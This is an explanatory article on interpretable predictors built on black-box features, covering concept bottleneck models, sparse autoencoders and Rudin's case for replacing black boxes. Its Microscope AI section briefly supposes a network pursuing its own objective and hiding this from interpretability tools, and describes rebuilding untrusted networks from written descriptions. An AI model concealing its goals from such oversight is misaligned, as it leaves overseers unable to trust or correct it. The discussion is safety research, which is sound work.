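# Building interpretable predictors from features extracted from black-box models

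## What these predictors are, and whether one should replace or describe the black box

An interpretable predictor built on black-box features is a machine learning system with two parts. A neural network turns a raw input, such as an email, an X-ray or a blood sample, into a set of measured properties. A much simpler model, often a short weighted sum, then turns those properties into a prediction. People build such systems because a large network on its own is a black box, meaning its designers can inspect every number inside it and still be unable to say why it gave a particular output. This is a problem in medicine, lending and criminal justice, where somebody may have to defend or overrule a decision. In the two-part design, the network still extracts the properties, but a person can see how the simpler model weighs them.

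### The parts

In every variant, an extractor computes features from the raw input, and a head uses those features to make a prediction. The extractor is usually a neural network, and the head is a simple model. A feature is any number the extractor computes for an input. A feature is a concept if it has a name or description that a person can check against the input, such as "this message demands a reply within a day".

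In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, the head takes only named concepts as input. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on CBMs, describes the model as a chain of three functions. An encoder g maps the input x to an internal code z, a second function h maps z to concept values c, and the head f computes the prediction y from c. The design assumes that x holds no further information about y once c is known. If there are too few concepts for that to be true, the prediction gets worse, or the concept values carry the missing information in ways their names do not cover, a fault known as leakage.

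Features can come from an existing network's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the network processes an input. A head can use these directly, but a single activation seldom matches anything a person would name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to represent a layer's activations with a few active features from a large set, and to reconstruct the activations from those few. Researchers hope that each feature then responds to one recognisable thing. Alternatively, a language model can answer a fixed question about each input, and its answer becomes the feature.

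The most common prediction head is linear. It multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds the results and a constant, the intercept. A linear head over five thousand features is no easier to read than the original network, so builders want sparsity, meaning that most weights are exactly zero and only a handful of terms remain. A generalized additive model (GAM) also adds up the features' contributions, but each contribution can follow a curve instead of a straight line. One can plot each curve, which may show, for example, that a patient's risk rises both when body temperature is too high and when it is too low. Either kind of head can learn from the true outcomes or from the outputs of a black box. Learning from a black box's outputs is called distillation, and the black box is called the teacher.

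### An email, by hand

In an invented example, a filter for fraudulent email uses three yes/no concepts. For one message, the extractor outputs "yes" for all three: the message demands action within a day, the sender's address does not match the company named in the message, and the recipient has never written to that address. The head has an intercept of −2.0 and the weights below.

| | Weight | Extractor's value | Contribution | Corrected value | Contribution |
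|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | | | −2.0 | | −2.0 |
| Demands action within a day | +1.5 | 1 | +1.5 | 1 | +1.5 |
| Address does not match company | +2.5 | 1 | +2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Recipient has written here before | −3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **2.0** | | **−0.5** |

A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts the score to a probability. A score of 2.0 gives 0.88, so the filter blocks the message. An employee recognises the address as belonging to the contractor that runs the company's payroll, which means the second concept's value was wrong. She sets it to 0, and the head recomputes the score as −0.5, which gives a probability of 0.38, so the filter lets the message through.

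Changing a concept's value by hand in this way is called an intervention, and it requires no retraining. She can also calculate which objections would change the decision. If she had objected only to the first concept, the score would have fallen to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62, so the filter would still have blocked the message. When the filter makes a mistake, she can check whether the extractor got the concepts wrong or the head weighted correct concepts badly. The two faults need different repairs, and Knab and colleagues count being able to tell them apart among the main attractions of the design.

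### Replacement or surrogate

Before fitting anything, the builder has to decide whether the interpretable predictor will replace the black box or describe it. A replacement makes the decisions itself, so it is tested on its accuracy on outcomes, such as whether the emails it blocked turned out to be fraudulent. A predictor that describes a black box still in use is called a surrogate, and the test is fidelity, meaning how closely its outputs match the black box's outputs, right or wrong.

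A head can be a good replacement for a black box but a poor description of it, or the reverse. Suppose the email head makes 10 mistakes on 100 messages. An older filter, A, also makes 10 mistakes, but on different messages. Replacing A with the head would not change accuracy, but the head describes A poorly because the two disagree on 20 of the 100 messages. Another older filter, B, makes only 6 mistakes, all on messages the head also gets wrong. The head agrees with B on 96 of the 100 messages, so it looks like a respectable surrogate, but replacing B with it would increase the errors from 6 to 10.

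For yes/no predictions, two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If their error rates are a and b, and both err on a share c of cases, they disagree on a share a + b − 2c. Two models that are each 90% accurate can therefore agree on anywhere from 80% to 100% of cases, depending on how often they err together.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The best-known argument for replacement is Cynthia Rudin's. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) holds that where a decision can seriously harm someone, the model itself should be readable, and that attaching an explanation to a black box is not enough. By an explanation she means a second model that reproduces most of the first one's behaviour. It cannot reproduce all of it, because then it could simply replace the black box. The explanation is therefore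 wrong on some inputs, and a user told that it is right 90% of the time cannot tell whether it is right in the case at hand.

While the black box remains in use, one can run both models on the same input and see whether their outputs differ, but this doesn't show whether they agree for different reasons. A surrogate can match the black box's outputs well while relying on a feature the black box doesn't use. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered even after accounting for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history.

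Rudin's case for interpretable models also uses COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of if-then rules, produced a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The two models had similar rates of true and false positives on data from Broward County, Florida. The shorter model also leaves less room for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. A judge can also easily see that the three rules ignore the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

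She therefore suggests a possible mandate that nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require anyone introducing a black box to report the accuracy of the interpretable alternatives.

How much the mandate would change depends on how often such an alternative exists. Rudin writes that she has yet to find a high-stakes application that needed a black box. She argues that a finite dataset usually admits many models with nearly the same accuracy, and that a larger and more varied set of these models is more likely to include a simple one. But this argument only makes a simple model likely, and her strongest examples use tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as age or number of arrests. An X-ray doesn't come with such columns. Knab and colleagues take the opposite general view, describing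 a persistent trade-off between accuracy and interpretability and calling full interpretability often impractical for images.

### The reply

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) concedes that explanations fitted after the fact only approximate what a black box does, but denies that this makes them worthless. It points out that human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgment, and that their colleagues rely on those reasons anyway. Science also constantly uses idealised models that are strictly false. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* makes a related argument against what it calls the rationalization objection, the charge that a separate explaining system can supply only a plausible story. Its argument treats understanding as the basic notion and draws on philosophy of science.

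Some evidence supports their view. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which radiologists using a black box with saliency masks, overlays that mark the influential regions of an image, were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than the black box alone. The radiologists more often followed the system when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong. Another study found that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. Hatherley and colleagues also report contrary results. In some experiments, explanations made people defer to the machine more, and empty explanations, which conveyed nothing about the system, won about as much reported trust as genuine ones.

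Showing that approximate explanations help somewhat does not quite answer Rudin's argument, because she objects to using them where an equally accurate readable model is available. The reply is stronger where no such model exists. The hospital must then run the black box with an explanation, run it without one, or give up some accuracy, which also harms patients. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) reports the charge that ranking interpretability above accuracy in medicine may be a "lethal prejudice". The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much predictive performance a readable model loses against the best black box on the same data, which can be measured.

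### A readable head on an unreadable extractor

Most systems in this field do not fully meet Rudin's demands. In the email filter, anyone can check how the mismatch concept changed the score, but not how the network decided that the address did not match. Knab and colleagues use the term "selective interpretability" for reasoning that is transparent at the level of concepts, though the way those concepts are extracted may remain complex.

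Rudin's examples suggest that she would accept some of this. She counts as interpretable a bird classifier that adds a special layer to the end of a deep network. The layer compares parts of a photograph with stored parts of training images, such as the typical head of a clay-colored sparrow, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the similarities. By her account, it was about as accurate as the networks it came from. The similarity measure is learned, but the weighted sum is the classifier's actual computation rather than a second model's approximation of it. The same is true of a linear head over concepts when it replaces the black box, but it comes with no guarantee about the concept values it receives. The employee could catch the payroll error because she can verify by looking that "the address does not match the company." If a feature had only a loose description, or none, she would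 have no way to check its value.

### Microscope AI

Researchers who worry about the safety of much more capable systems have a more radical version of replacement. Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time, proposed using a trained network as a microscope. People would study what it has learned about the world and act on that knowledge themselves, without ever putting the network in charge of anything. In his example, most people want translations from Google Translate, but someone using it as a microscope would want access to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in it.

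Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, turned this into a two-step plan. The first step is to train a predictive model, using interpretability tools throughout to confirm that it is only modelling the data and not pursuing an objective of its own. The second is to extract what the model has learned and use it to guide human decisions. Hubinger saw difficulties with both steps. Nobody has a clean way to separate modelling from optimising, since a good enough model of the world may have to work out what agents in it would do. The tools would also have to detect that the network was pursuing its own objective before it became able to hide this. Human insight is too slow for tasks such as fine motor control, though it might suffice for a small number of large decisions. Olah himself thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with systems that act, and had more hope for using interpretability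 to audit models before release.

People already do something like this on a small scale. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, examines Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter network that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. Goodfire trained an SAE on the network's last layer and found that nine features accounted for most of the network's performance in classifying the disease. All nine tracked fragment length, which was a surprise because earlier work had tied the disease to chemical marks on DNA.

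The team then built a predictor that doesn't use the network. They computed seven statistics of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, giving 2,478 candidate features. They kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 resamplings of the training data. A logistic regression on these features, which is the same kind of linear head as the email filter's, scored an AUROC of 0.78 on a separate group of 25 people. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, so 0.5 is guessing. Because the group is so small, the 95% interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95. The same procedure with the previously reported kinds of marker gave 0.55 and 0.54.

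The extractor here is readable too, since anyone can measure the length of a DNA fragment, and in that respect the model meets Rudin's standard more fully than a CBM does. The model is also purely a replacement for Pleiades. Goodfire scored it against diagnoses and reported no measure of its agreement with Pleiades, so the result is little evidence of how closely the 11 features reproduce the larger network's behavior. The result also doesn't settle whether fragment length reflects the disease or how the samples were collected, a possibility Goodfire raises.

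A related proposal from alignment researchers addresses the chance that the interpretation is mistaken. The builders interpret an untrusted network, write down in plain language what each component appears to do, and remove or correct anything objectionable in that description. They then build a new model from the description, training each component to imitate a person who carries out the function as written. For a network that recognises cars, one new component would learn from human labels where the wheels and windows are, and another would learn to infer the car's position from those answers. The builders could then distil all the components into a single network to save computing power.

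Replacing the black box is attractive because mistakes in interpreting it then show up in testing. Say an analyst decides that some unit in the old email filter detects mismatched addresses, when in fact it responds to bulk mail. If the old filter stays in service, the analyst holds a false belief about a running system, and the filter's performance won't reveal the error. If the analyst instead trains a new component on human judgments about addresses, that component will detect mismatched addresses, but the new filter will miss whatever the bulk-mail signal used to catch, and testing will show the loss. The mistake reduces performance but not safety, at least if safety means that the model is not running on reasoning nobody knows about. In a hospital, though, lost performance is also a harm.

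The scheme needs an account of nearly everything the network does, which may be more than an ordinary audit requires. It also assumes that a component trained on human labels learns what the labels mean and not a shortcut that fits them. Choosing the size of the components is difficult too, because very small ones are easy to describe exactly but explain little of the model's overall behaviour, while large ones are meaningful to a person who may be unable to carry out their functions by hand. One suggested compromise is to run a small uninterpreted network alongside the named components to recover lost accuracy. This network is a side channel, a path from input to prediction that bypasses the concepts, so it brings back a little of the black box that the scheme was meant to remove.

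## Obtaining features from named concepts

The most direct way to get a feature that a person can check is to name it first and then train a network to detect it. Knab and colleagues divide this work into semantics, which is deciding which concepts to use and what each one means, and grounding, which is tying each concept to patterns in the input. In the first concept bottleneck models (CBMs), people chose the concepts and supplied the labels used for grounding. Language models now write many of the concept lists, and vision models supply many of the labels. CBMs therefore take much less work to build, but it is harder to be sure that their concepts mean what their names suggest.

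### The original recipe

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method that needs the input, the outcome, and a value for each concept for every training example. The builder resizes one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, then trains the network to reduce two penalties, called losses. The concept loss measures how far each unit's output is from the labelled value of its concept. The task loss measures how far the final prediction is from the true outcome. Once the model is in use, the network predicts the concepts, so nobody has to label them.

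Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training. In independent training, the extractor learns from the concept labels and the head learns from the true concept values. The head meets the extractor's imperfect guesses only when the model is in use. Sequential training uses the same extractor but fits the head to its predictions, so the head can adjust to concepts that the extractor detects badly. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

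task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses),

where λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary black box. As λ grows very large, the result approaches sequential training. In between, training can shift what a concept unit responds to if that improves the prediction.

They tried this on two tasks. In one, the model graded arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a four-step scale, using ten concepts that radiologists had graded, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. In the other, it identified which of 200 bird species appeared in each of 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The bird model had a linear head. The X-ray model's head was a small three-layer network, so a person could read its concepts but couldn't easily see how it combined them.

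| Training | Typical error in arthritis grade (RMSE) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Black box | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on the X-rays, and the sequential model matched the black box with only about a quarter of the data. Every version was less accurate than the black box on the birds, by margins ranging from 2.4 percentage points for joint training to almost 7 for sequential training.

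The X-ray task suits the method unusually well because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. The labels may also have helped. For most concepts, the study that collected the X-rays assessed only patients who had arthritis in at least one knee at some point, and the researchers entered zero for everyone else. A zero for "bone spur" could therefore mean that the patient had never had arthritis, so no radiologist had looked for a spur.

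The extractors detected the concepts well, getting about 3% of concept values wrong on the birds. Koh and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the same concepts from the activations of an already trained black box, which got about 9% wrong. They concluded that training with concepts from the start helps if the builder knows which ones practitioners use.

To test interventions, the team simulated a perfect expert by replacing predicted concept values with those in the dataset. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model had the lowest error once all ten were correct, since its head had learned from true values, but it did slightly worse than the others with no corrections. When the team set λ too low on the X-rays, the concept units matched their labels less closely, and correcting them made the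 predictions slightly worse. A linear head, though easier to interpret, benefited less from corrections than the three-layer one, even though the two were similarly accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference.

Corrections also helped on the bird task, but a large improvement required correcting several groups of attributes. No radiologist or birdwatcher took part in either test, so the gains show what error-free corrections would achieve.

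The bottleneck also made the bird model less dependent on backgrounds. To test this, the team pasted each species onto its own type of scenery for training, then reshuffled the scenery for testing. The black box misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint model 48.2%. An attribute such as a black wing occurs in many species, and so against many backgrounds, which makes the scenery less useful to the extractor.

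### Adding concepts to a finished network

The labels are the main expense. The bird dataset has labels for 312 attributes of each photograph, about 3.7 million in total, and few datasets have anything similar. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) introduced the post-hoc CBM, which doesn't need concept labels on the training data. It uses a trained network, called the backbone, without changing its weights. For each image, the backbone produces an embedding, a list of numbers taken from one of its last layers.

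To add a concept such as "stripes", the builder collects images with stripes and images without them, which can come from a different dataset. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 50 pairs per concept. A linear classifier finds the boundary that best separates the embeddings of the two groups, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary becomes the concept's vector, v. For a new image with embedding z, the concept's value is z·v/|v|², which measures how far the embedding extends in that direction. The builder then fits a sparse linear head that predicts the true outcomes from these values, leaving the black-box model unchanged.

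A post-hoc CBM classified skin lesions as malignant or benign using eight dermatological concepts, such as a blue-whitish veil, taken from another dataset. Its AUROC was 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. On a second collection of lesions, the post-hoc CBM scored 0.736 and the original network 0.821. The paper describes both results as matching the original, which is hard to accept for the second. The drop was even larger on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where a post-hoc CBM with 170 general visual concepts reached 52.0% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the original network.

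If the concepts do not predict the outcome well enough, the builder can keep the head fixed, fit a second linear model directly from the embedding to the outcome, and add its output to the head's. This residual model raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 68.0%, but it means the weights on the named concepts no longer account for the whole prediction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the residual model changed the prediction mainly where the concept head was wrong, though they accept that it may dominate when the concepts are poor.

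A user can also edit the head's weights, which changes the model for every future input. In one experiment, 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers looked at models trained on misleading photographs, such as keyboards that always had a cat nearby. They saw the ten concepts that contributed most to the affected class and deleted those that made no sense. This took about 34 seconds per model and raised accuracy on photographs without the misleading object from 62.0% to 71.9%. Deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered accuracy to 60.4%, while retraining on photographs without the misleading object raised it to 82.4%.

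### Letting machines write and label the concepts

Even 50 pairs of images per concept is a lot of work if there are thousands of concepts. Most of the methods that take less work use CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on captioned images so that an image and a text that fits it get similar vectors. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) explain in *CHOQOLATE* that the dot product of the two vectors can then serve as a concept score, with no annotation. For example, a builder can type "stripes" and score every image in a collection.

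Yuksekgonul and colleagues used CLIP's text vectors in place of the concept vectors they had learned from photographs. They took the concepts from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers", and accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 52.0% to 60.0%. This works only if the backbone is CLIP's image encoder, because CLIP's text vectors have no meaning in another network's embedding space. They also found CLIP less reliable for specialised concepts such as the blue-whitish veil.

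The label-free CBM of Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, works with any image network. It has four steps:

1. GPT-3, a language model, lists the most important features for recognising each class, the things people commonly see around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Filters remove concepts that are longer than 30 characters, too close to a class name or to one another, or absent from the training images according to CLIP.
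2. CLIP scores every training image against every remaining concept.
3. A new linear layer on top of the frozen backbone learns to reproduce the pattern of those scores. The measure of similarity standardises both sets of values and cubes them before comparing them, so the images with the strongest scores count most. The builder drops any concept that the layer still tracks poorly on held-out images.
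4. A sparse linear head learns to predict the outcome from the concept layer.

CLIP is needed only during training. Oikarinen and colleagues built the first CBM for ImageNet, a standard dataset of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The model had 4,505 concepts, of which the head used 25 to 35 per class, and it reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the original network. Their model for the bird dataset used 211 concepts from GPT-3 and no human-provided attributes, and it reached 74.3%, compared with 76.7% for the original network.

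LaBo, introduced in *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022), doesn't train an extractor. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, and a smaller language model cuts them into short phrases. LaBo then chooses 50 phrases per class, adding at each step the phrase that most improves a score with two parts. One part rewards phrases that CLIP matches to only a few classes. The other rewards variety by checking that every candidate phrase is similar to at least one chosen phrase. The concept values are the dot products of CLIP's image and phrase embeddings, so only the head needs training. The head's initial weight for a phrase and a class is higher if GPT-3 proposed that phrase for that class.

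This head start matters most when data are scarce. Averaged over 11 datasets, LaBo was 63.4% accurate with one labelled image per class, compared with 51.7% for a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings. With all the training data, the linear classifier was more accurate, at 87.4% to LaBo's 85.7%.

A CLIP score describes the whole image, and it can be high for a concept that isn't in the image. Kazmierczak and colleagues found that "tail" scores rise on close-ups of a cat's face. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) returns to yes/no labels but assigns them automatically. A language model proposes concepts for each class. For every training image, an object detector called Grounding DINO searches for the concepts on that class's list and draws a box around each one it finds. A confident box counts as "yes". Concepts that never get a box drop out, which removes non-visual ones such as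 "loud music", which an earlier label-free CBM had used. A concept layer on top of the backbone learns from these labels, with extra training on crops that show a single box, and feeds into a sparse head.

| Method | Who writes the list | Source of concept values for training | Parts that learn | Parts that stay frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CBM | Experts | People label the training data | Extractor and head | Few or none |
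| Post-hoc CBM | Experts or ConceptNet | Labelled images from elsewhere, or CLIP's text vectors | Concept vectors (unless from CLIP) and head | Backbone |
| Label-free CBM | GPT-3 | CLIP scores | Concept layer and head | Backbone and CLIP |
| LaBo | GPT-3 | CLIP scores | Head | CLIP |
| VLG-CBM | A language model | An object detector's boxes | Concept layer and head | Usually the backbone; the detector |

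### Who should write the list

A concept list written by an expert uses the vocabulary of the people who will later check the model, and in medicine the expert can often start from a standard set of signs. Existing records may already contain the information needed to label the concepts. For example, *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) uses a chest X-ray dataset whose yes/no concept labels come from radiologists' written reports.

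Language models are cheaper and cover more classes, but they often list facts that an image cannot show. For the Barberton daisy, one of LaBo's top three concepts was that the flower is named after the city of Barberton. Knab and colleagues note that replacing human labels with a model like CLIP may trade one limiting assumption for another, since the builder then depends on that model to recognise the concepts. For a high-stakes decision, an expert's list seems worth the cost, even if machines do some of the labelling, because people can only correct concepts they know how to judge.

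### How many concepts

More concepts usually improve predictions, but the gains shrink quickly. When trained on all the data, LaBo had an average accuracy of 79.0% with one concept per class, 83.8% with five, 84.7% with ten and 85.7% with fifty. In principle, eight yes/no concepts could distinguish 200 bird species, since they allow 256 combinations, but a birdwatcher probably couldn't interpret such a compact code.

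When the list of concepts is long, high accuracy is also weak evidence that the concepts mean anything. Srivastava and colleagues proved that if there are at least as many concepts as the embedding has dimensions, a linear head can reproduce any linear classifier on that embedding even when the concept directions are random, because the resulting concept values together still contain all the information in the embedding. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses random concept directions to test post-hoc CBMs for the same problem.

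The builder can also shorten the list by sharing concepts between classes. *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier for aeroplanes, birds, dogs and horses. If each class has its own list, as in LaBo, "a tail" appears four times. If all classes share one list, as in a label-free CBM, it appears once, but "hooves" can influence the score for aeroplanes.

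One method lets a concept belong to some classes and not others. A language model generates concepts from a few photographs of each class. The method then merges concepts whose CLIP scores follow almost the same pattern across the training images, assigns the merged concept to every class that had one of the originals, and limits how many concepts can belong to only one class. It was the most accurate of nine concept-based methods on all 11 datasets tested, and used on average 7,647 fewer concepts per dataset than one that takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder. Merging by score risks combining different concepts that CLIP can't distinguish.

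### Hard or soft values

A concept value can be hard, meaning a category (usually yes or no), or soft, meaning a score or probability. Knab and colleagues report that most CBMs use soft values, which are easier to train and can represent uncertainty or partial presence. Soft values are also more prone to leakage, because a score can carry more information than a yes or no.

Soft values can also be awkward to correct. In two of the three versions of Koh and colleagues' bird model, the head took raw scores with no upper limit, so there was no obvious number to enter for "yes". The researchers used a value near the top of the range seen in training. When the joint model's head took probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

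With either type, zero can be ambiguous. Knab and colleagues point out that a zero for "outdoors" might mean the photograph was taken indoors, there is little evidence either way, or nobody knows. If users will be correcting concepts, a separate value for "unknown" would help.

### Labels for each image or each class

Non-expert crowdworkers labelled the bird photographs, and some called a belly red where others called it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings", even in photographs where the wings were hidden. This removes a lot of noise and requires only 22,400 values, one for each of 112 attributes in each of 200 species.

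Because the label now depends only on the species, an extractor can get "black wings" right by recognising a crow, without looking at its wings. This shortcut is harder with the X-ray labels because two knees with the same grade can have different concept values, as *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) notes. Species-level labels also inflate the intervention results on birds, since each correction reveals information about the correct species. Koh and colleagues themselves call those results optimistic.

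Automatic labels can have a milder version of the same problem. VLG-CBM and the partially shared method both examine each image, but they assign it only concepts listed for its class. A crow with visibly black wings gets no label for them if the language model left "black wings" off the crow's list. Labeling each image without reference to its class is safer when people will be correcting individual cases.

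All of these methods except the original CBM usually rely on a frozen backbone, which can only supply concepts that its embedding already contains. A list written in advance may include concepts that the network barely represents and omit others that it represents well. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) therefore extracts concepts from the network's embeddings first, then uses a multimodal language model to describe and score them.

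## Obtaining features by decomposing the model's own activations

Extracting features first and naming them afterwards avoids listing concepts that the network barely represents, but it gives the builder less control over what the features mean. Some features match an ordinary word, some take a clumsy phrase to describe, and some match no concept a person would recognise.

### The sparse autoencoder

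Single units in a network seldom match anything a person would name. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks learn more features than they have units, so they store each feature as a direction across many units. An SAE is meant to recover those directions.

Let a be the list of activations that one layer produces for one input. In the version used by De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, an encoder turns a into feature values h, and a decoder turns h back into an approximation â of the activations:

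h = ReLU(W_E(a − b_D) + b_E)

â = W_D h + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices W_E and W_D and the constants b_E and b_D come from training. Each column of W_D is one feature's direction, so the decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Training minimises the average over all inputs of

‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

where ‖a − â‖² is the squared reconstruction error and ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the feature values. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. On ImageNet, De Santis and colleagues' SAE had 8,192 features, of which about 39 were active for an average image.

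The penalty on ‖h‖₁ also shrinks the values of features that ought to be active, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. TopK SAEs avoid this by keeping only the k largest values for each input, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each feature. None of these versions requires concept labels or outcomes. The training objective doesn't directly reward features for being understandable, though sparsity often makes them so.

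### One value per document or image

A language model produces a separate list of activations for every token (a word or piece of a word), and many image networks produce one for every patch of the image. But a head needs one value per feature for the whole input. The usual solution is max-pooling, which takes the feature's highest value anywhere in the input. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) does this for image patches and for tokens. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) does it for tokens at four layers of a language model and joins the results into one list.

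Max-pooling keeps a feature that appears in only one place, which averaging would dilute. But it ignores how often the feature appears, so a review that uses the word "thorough" once can get the same value as one that uses it ten times.

### Writing a description and scoring it

Dugan and colleagues use a typical procedure for naming a feature with a language model. They sort the training documents into bins by the feature's highest value in each document, with a separate bin for documents where it is inactive. They take ten documents from across the bins, crop each one around its most active token, and highlight every token where the feature exceeds 10% of its overall maximum. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, then describes the feature in at most 20 words.

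To score the description, they give it to the same model along with 50 documents and ask it which bin each document came from. The score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true bins. It is 1 if the model puts the documents in the right order and about 0 if the description doesn't help.

A description can score well and still be too broad. For example, if a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", and "Tom" never appears in any other context in the data, the description "the word Tom" would get a perfect score. In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues had language models turn some of the descriptions into text-matching rules. About half of the rules matched their features almost perfectly, and the rest also matched text where the feature was inactive.

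Lamsiyah and colleagues count successful prediction on unseen examples as only moderate evidence for a feature's description. Stronger evidence requires testing on hard negatives, which resemble the feature's usual examples but lack the named property. They also cite experiments in which sparse autoencoders fitted to networks with random weights received description scores similar to those from trained networks, so a good score doesn't show that the network learned the feature.

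### From discovered features to a bottleneck

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) built a CBM from SAE features without using a language model. They trained an SAE on CLIP embeddings of a general collection of web images. Because CLIP puts images and text in the same space, they could compare each feature's decoder direction with the embeddings of 20,000 common English words and name the feature after the closest word. They then froze the SAE and fitted a sparse linear head for each new task.

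With the larger of two CLIP encoders, this model was 79.5% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for a linear classifier on CLIP's raw embeddings. Both were 55.1% accurate on Places365, a dataset of scenes. The same features served every task, so the builder had to find and name them only once.

The names depended heavily on the word list. Two features received the name "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those phrases to the list gave them different names, while removing "bridge" produced the names "prague" and "lisbon". In a user study, people found the SAE's features more consistent than CLIP's own units and their names more accurate. Features whose direction was far from every word were often uninterpretable.

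Rao and colleagues also tested whether the names were good enough to guide corrections. They trained a head with five concepts per class to tell land birds from water birds, using photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird. Keeping only the concepts related to birds raised accuracy on photographs without that pattern from 82.8% to 89.4%. For water birds on land, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 71.3%.

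This method works only with CLIP, and its predictions can draw on very many concepts. When De Santis and colleagues limited it to about five concepts per prediction, its accuracy on ImageNet fell to 60.2%. *Concepts from Representations* also applies an SAE to CLIP. It names each feature from the images that activate it most, rather than from the word list, and drops concepts to which a language model gives low ratings.

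### Five concepts per prediction

De Santis and colleagues' mechanistic CBM works with any trained image network. After training the SAE, they remove features that are almost never active. For each remaining feature, they show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it, half of them chosen to look similar to the first ten. GPT-4.1 then proposes a short name, which is not allowed to be a class name. Finally, they merge features whose names mean nearly the same thing.

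At this point De Santis and colleagues stop using the SAE's values, because a name is only a hypothesis about what a feature responds to. GPT-4.1 labels up to about 1,000 images per concept by whether they show the concept, and a new layer on top of the frozen network learns to predict those labels. A sparse linear head then predicts the outcome from that layer. A misnamed feature shows up as lost accuracy, as in the alignment researchers' proposal to rebuild a network from a written description of its parts. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the new layer is also a black box and may rely on shortcuts.

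To measure how many concepts a prediction uses, they multiply each concept's value by its weight, ignore the sign, and count how many of the largest products make up 95% of the total. They average this count over all images and classes to get the number of contributing concepts, and adjust the head's sparsity until that number reaches five. *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (MIT News, 2026) describes this as restricting the model to five concepts for each prediction. But five is an average, so some predictions use more, and concepts left out of the count can still have a small influence.

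| Task | Original network | Mechanistic CBM, about 5 concepts | Best other CBM, about 5 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| 7 types of skin lesion | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

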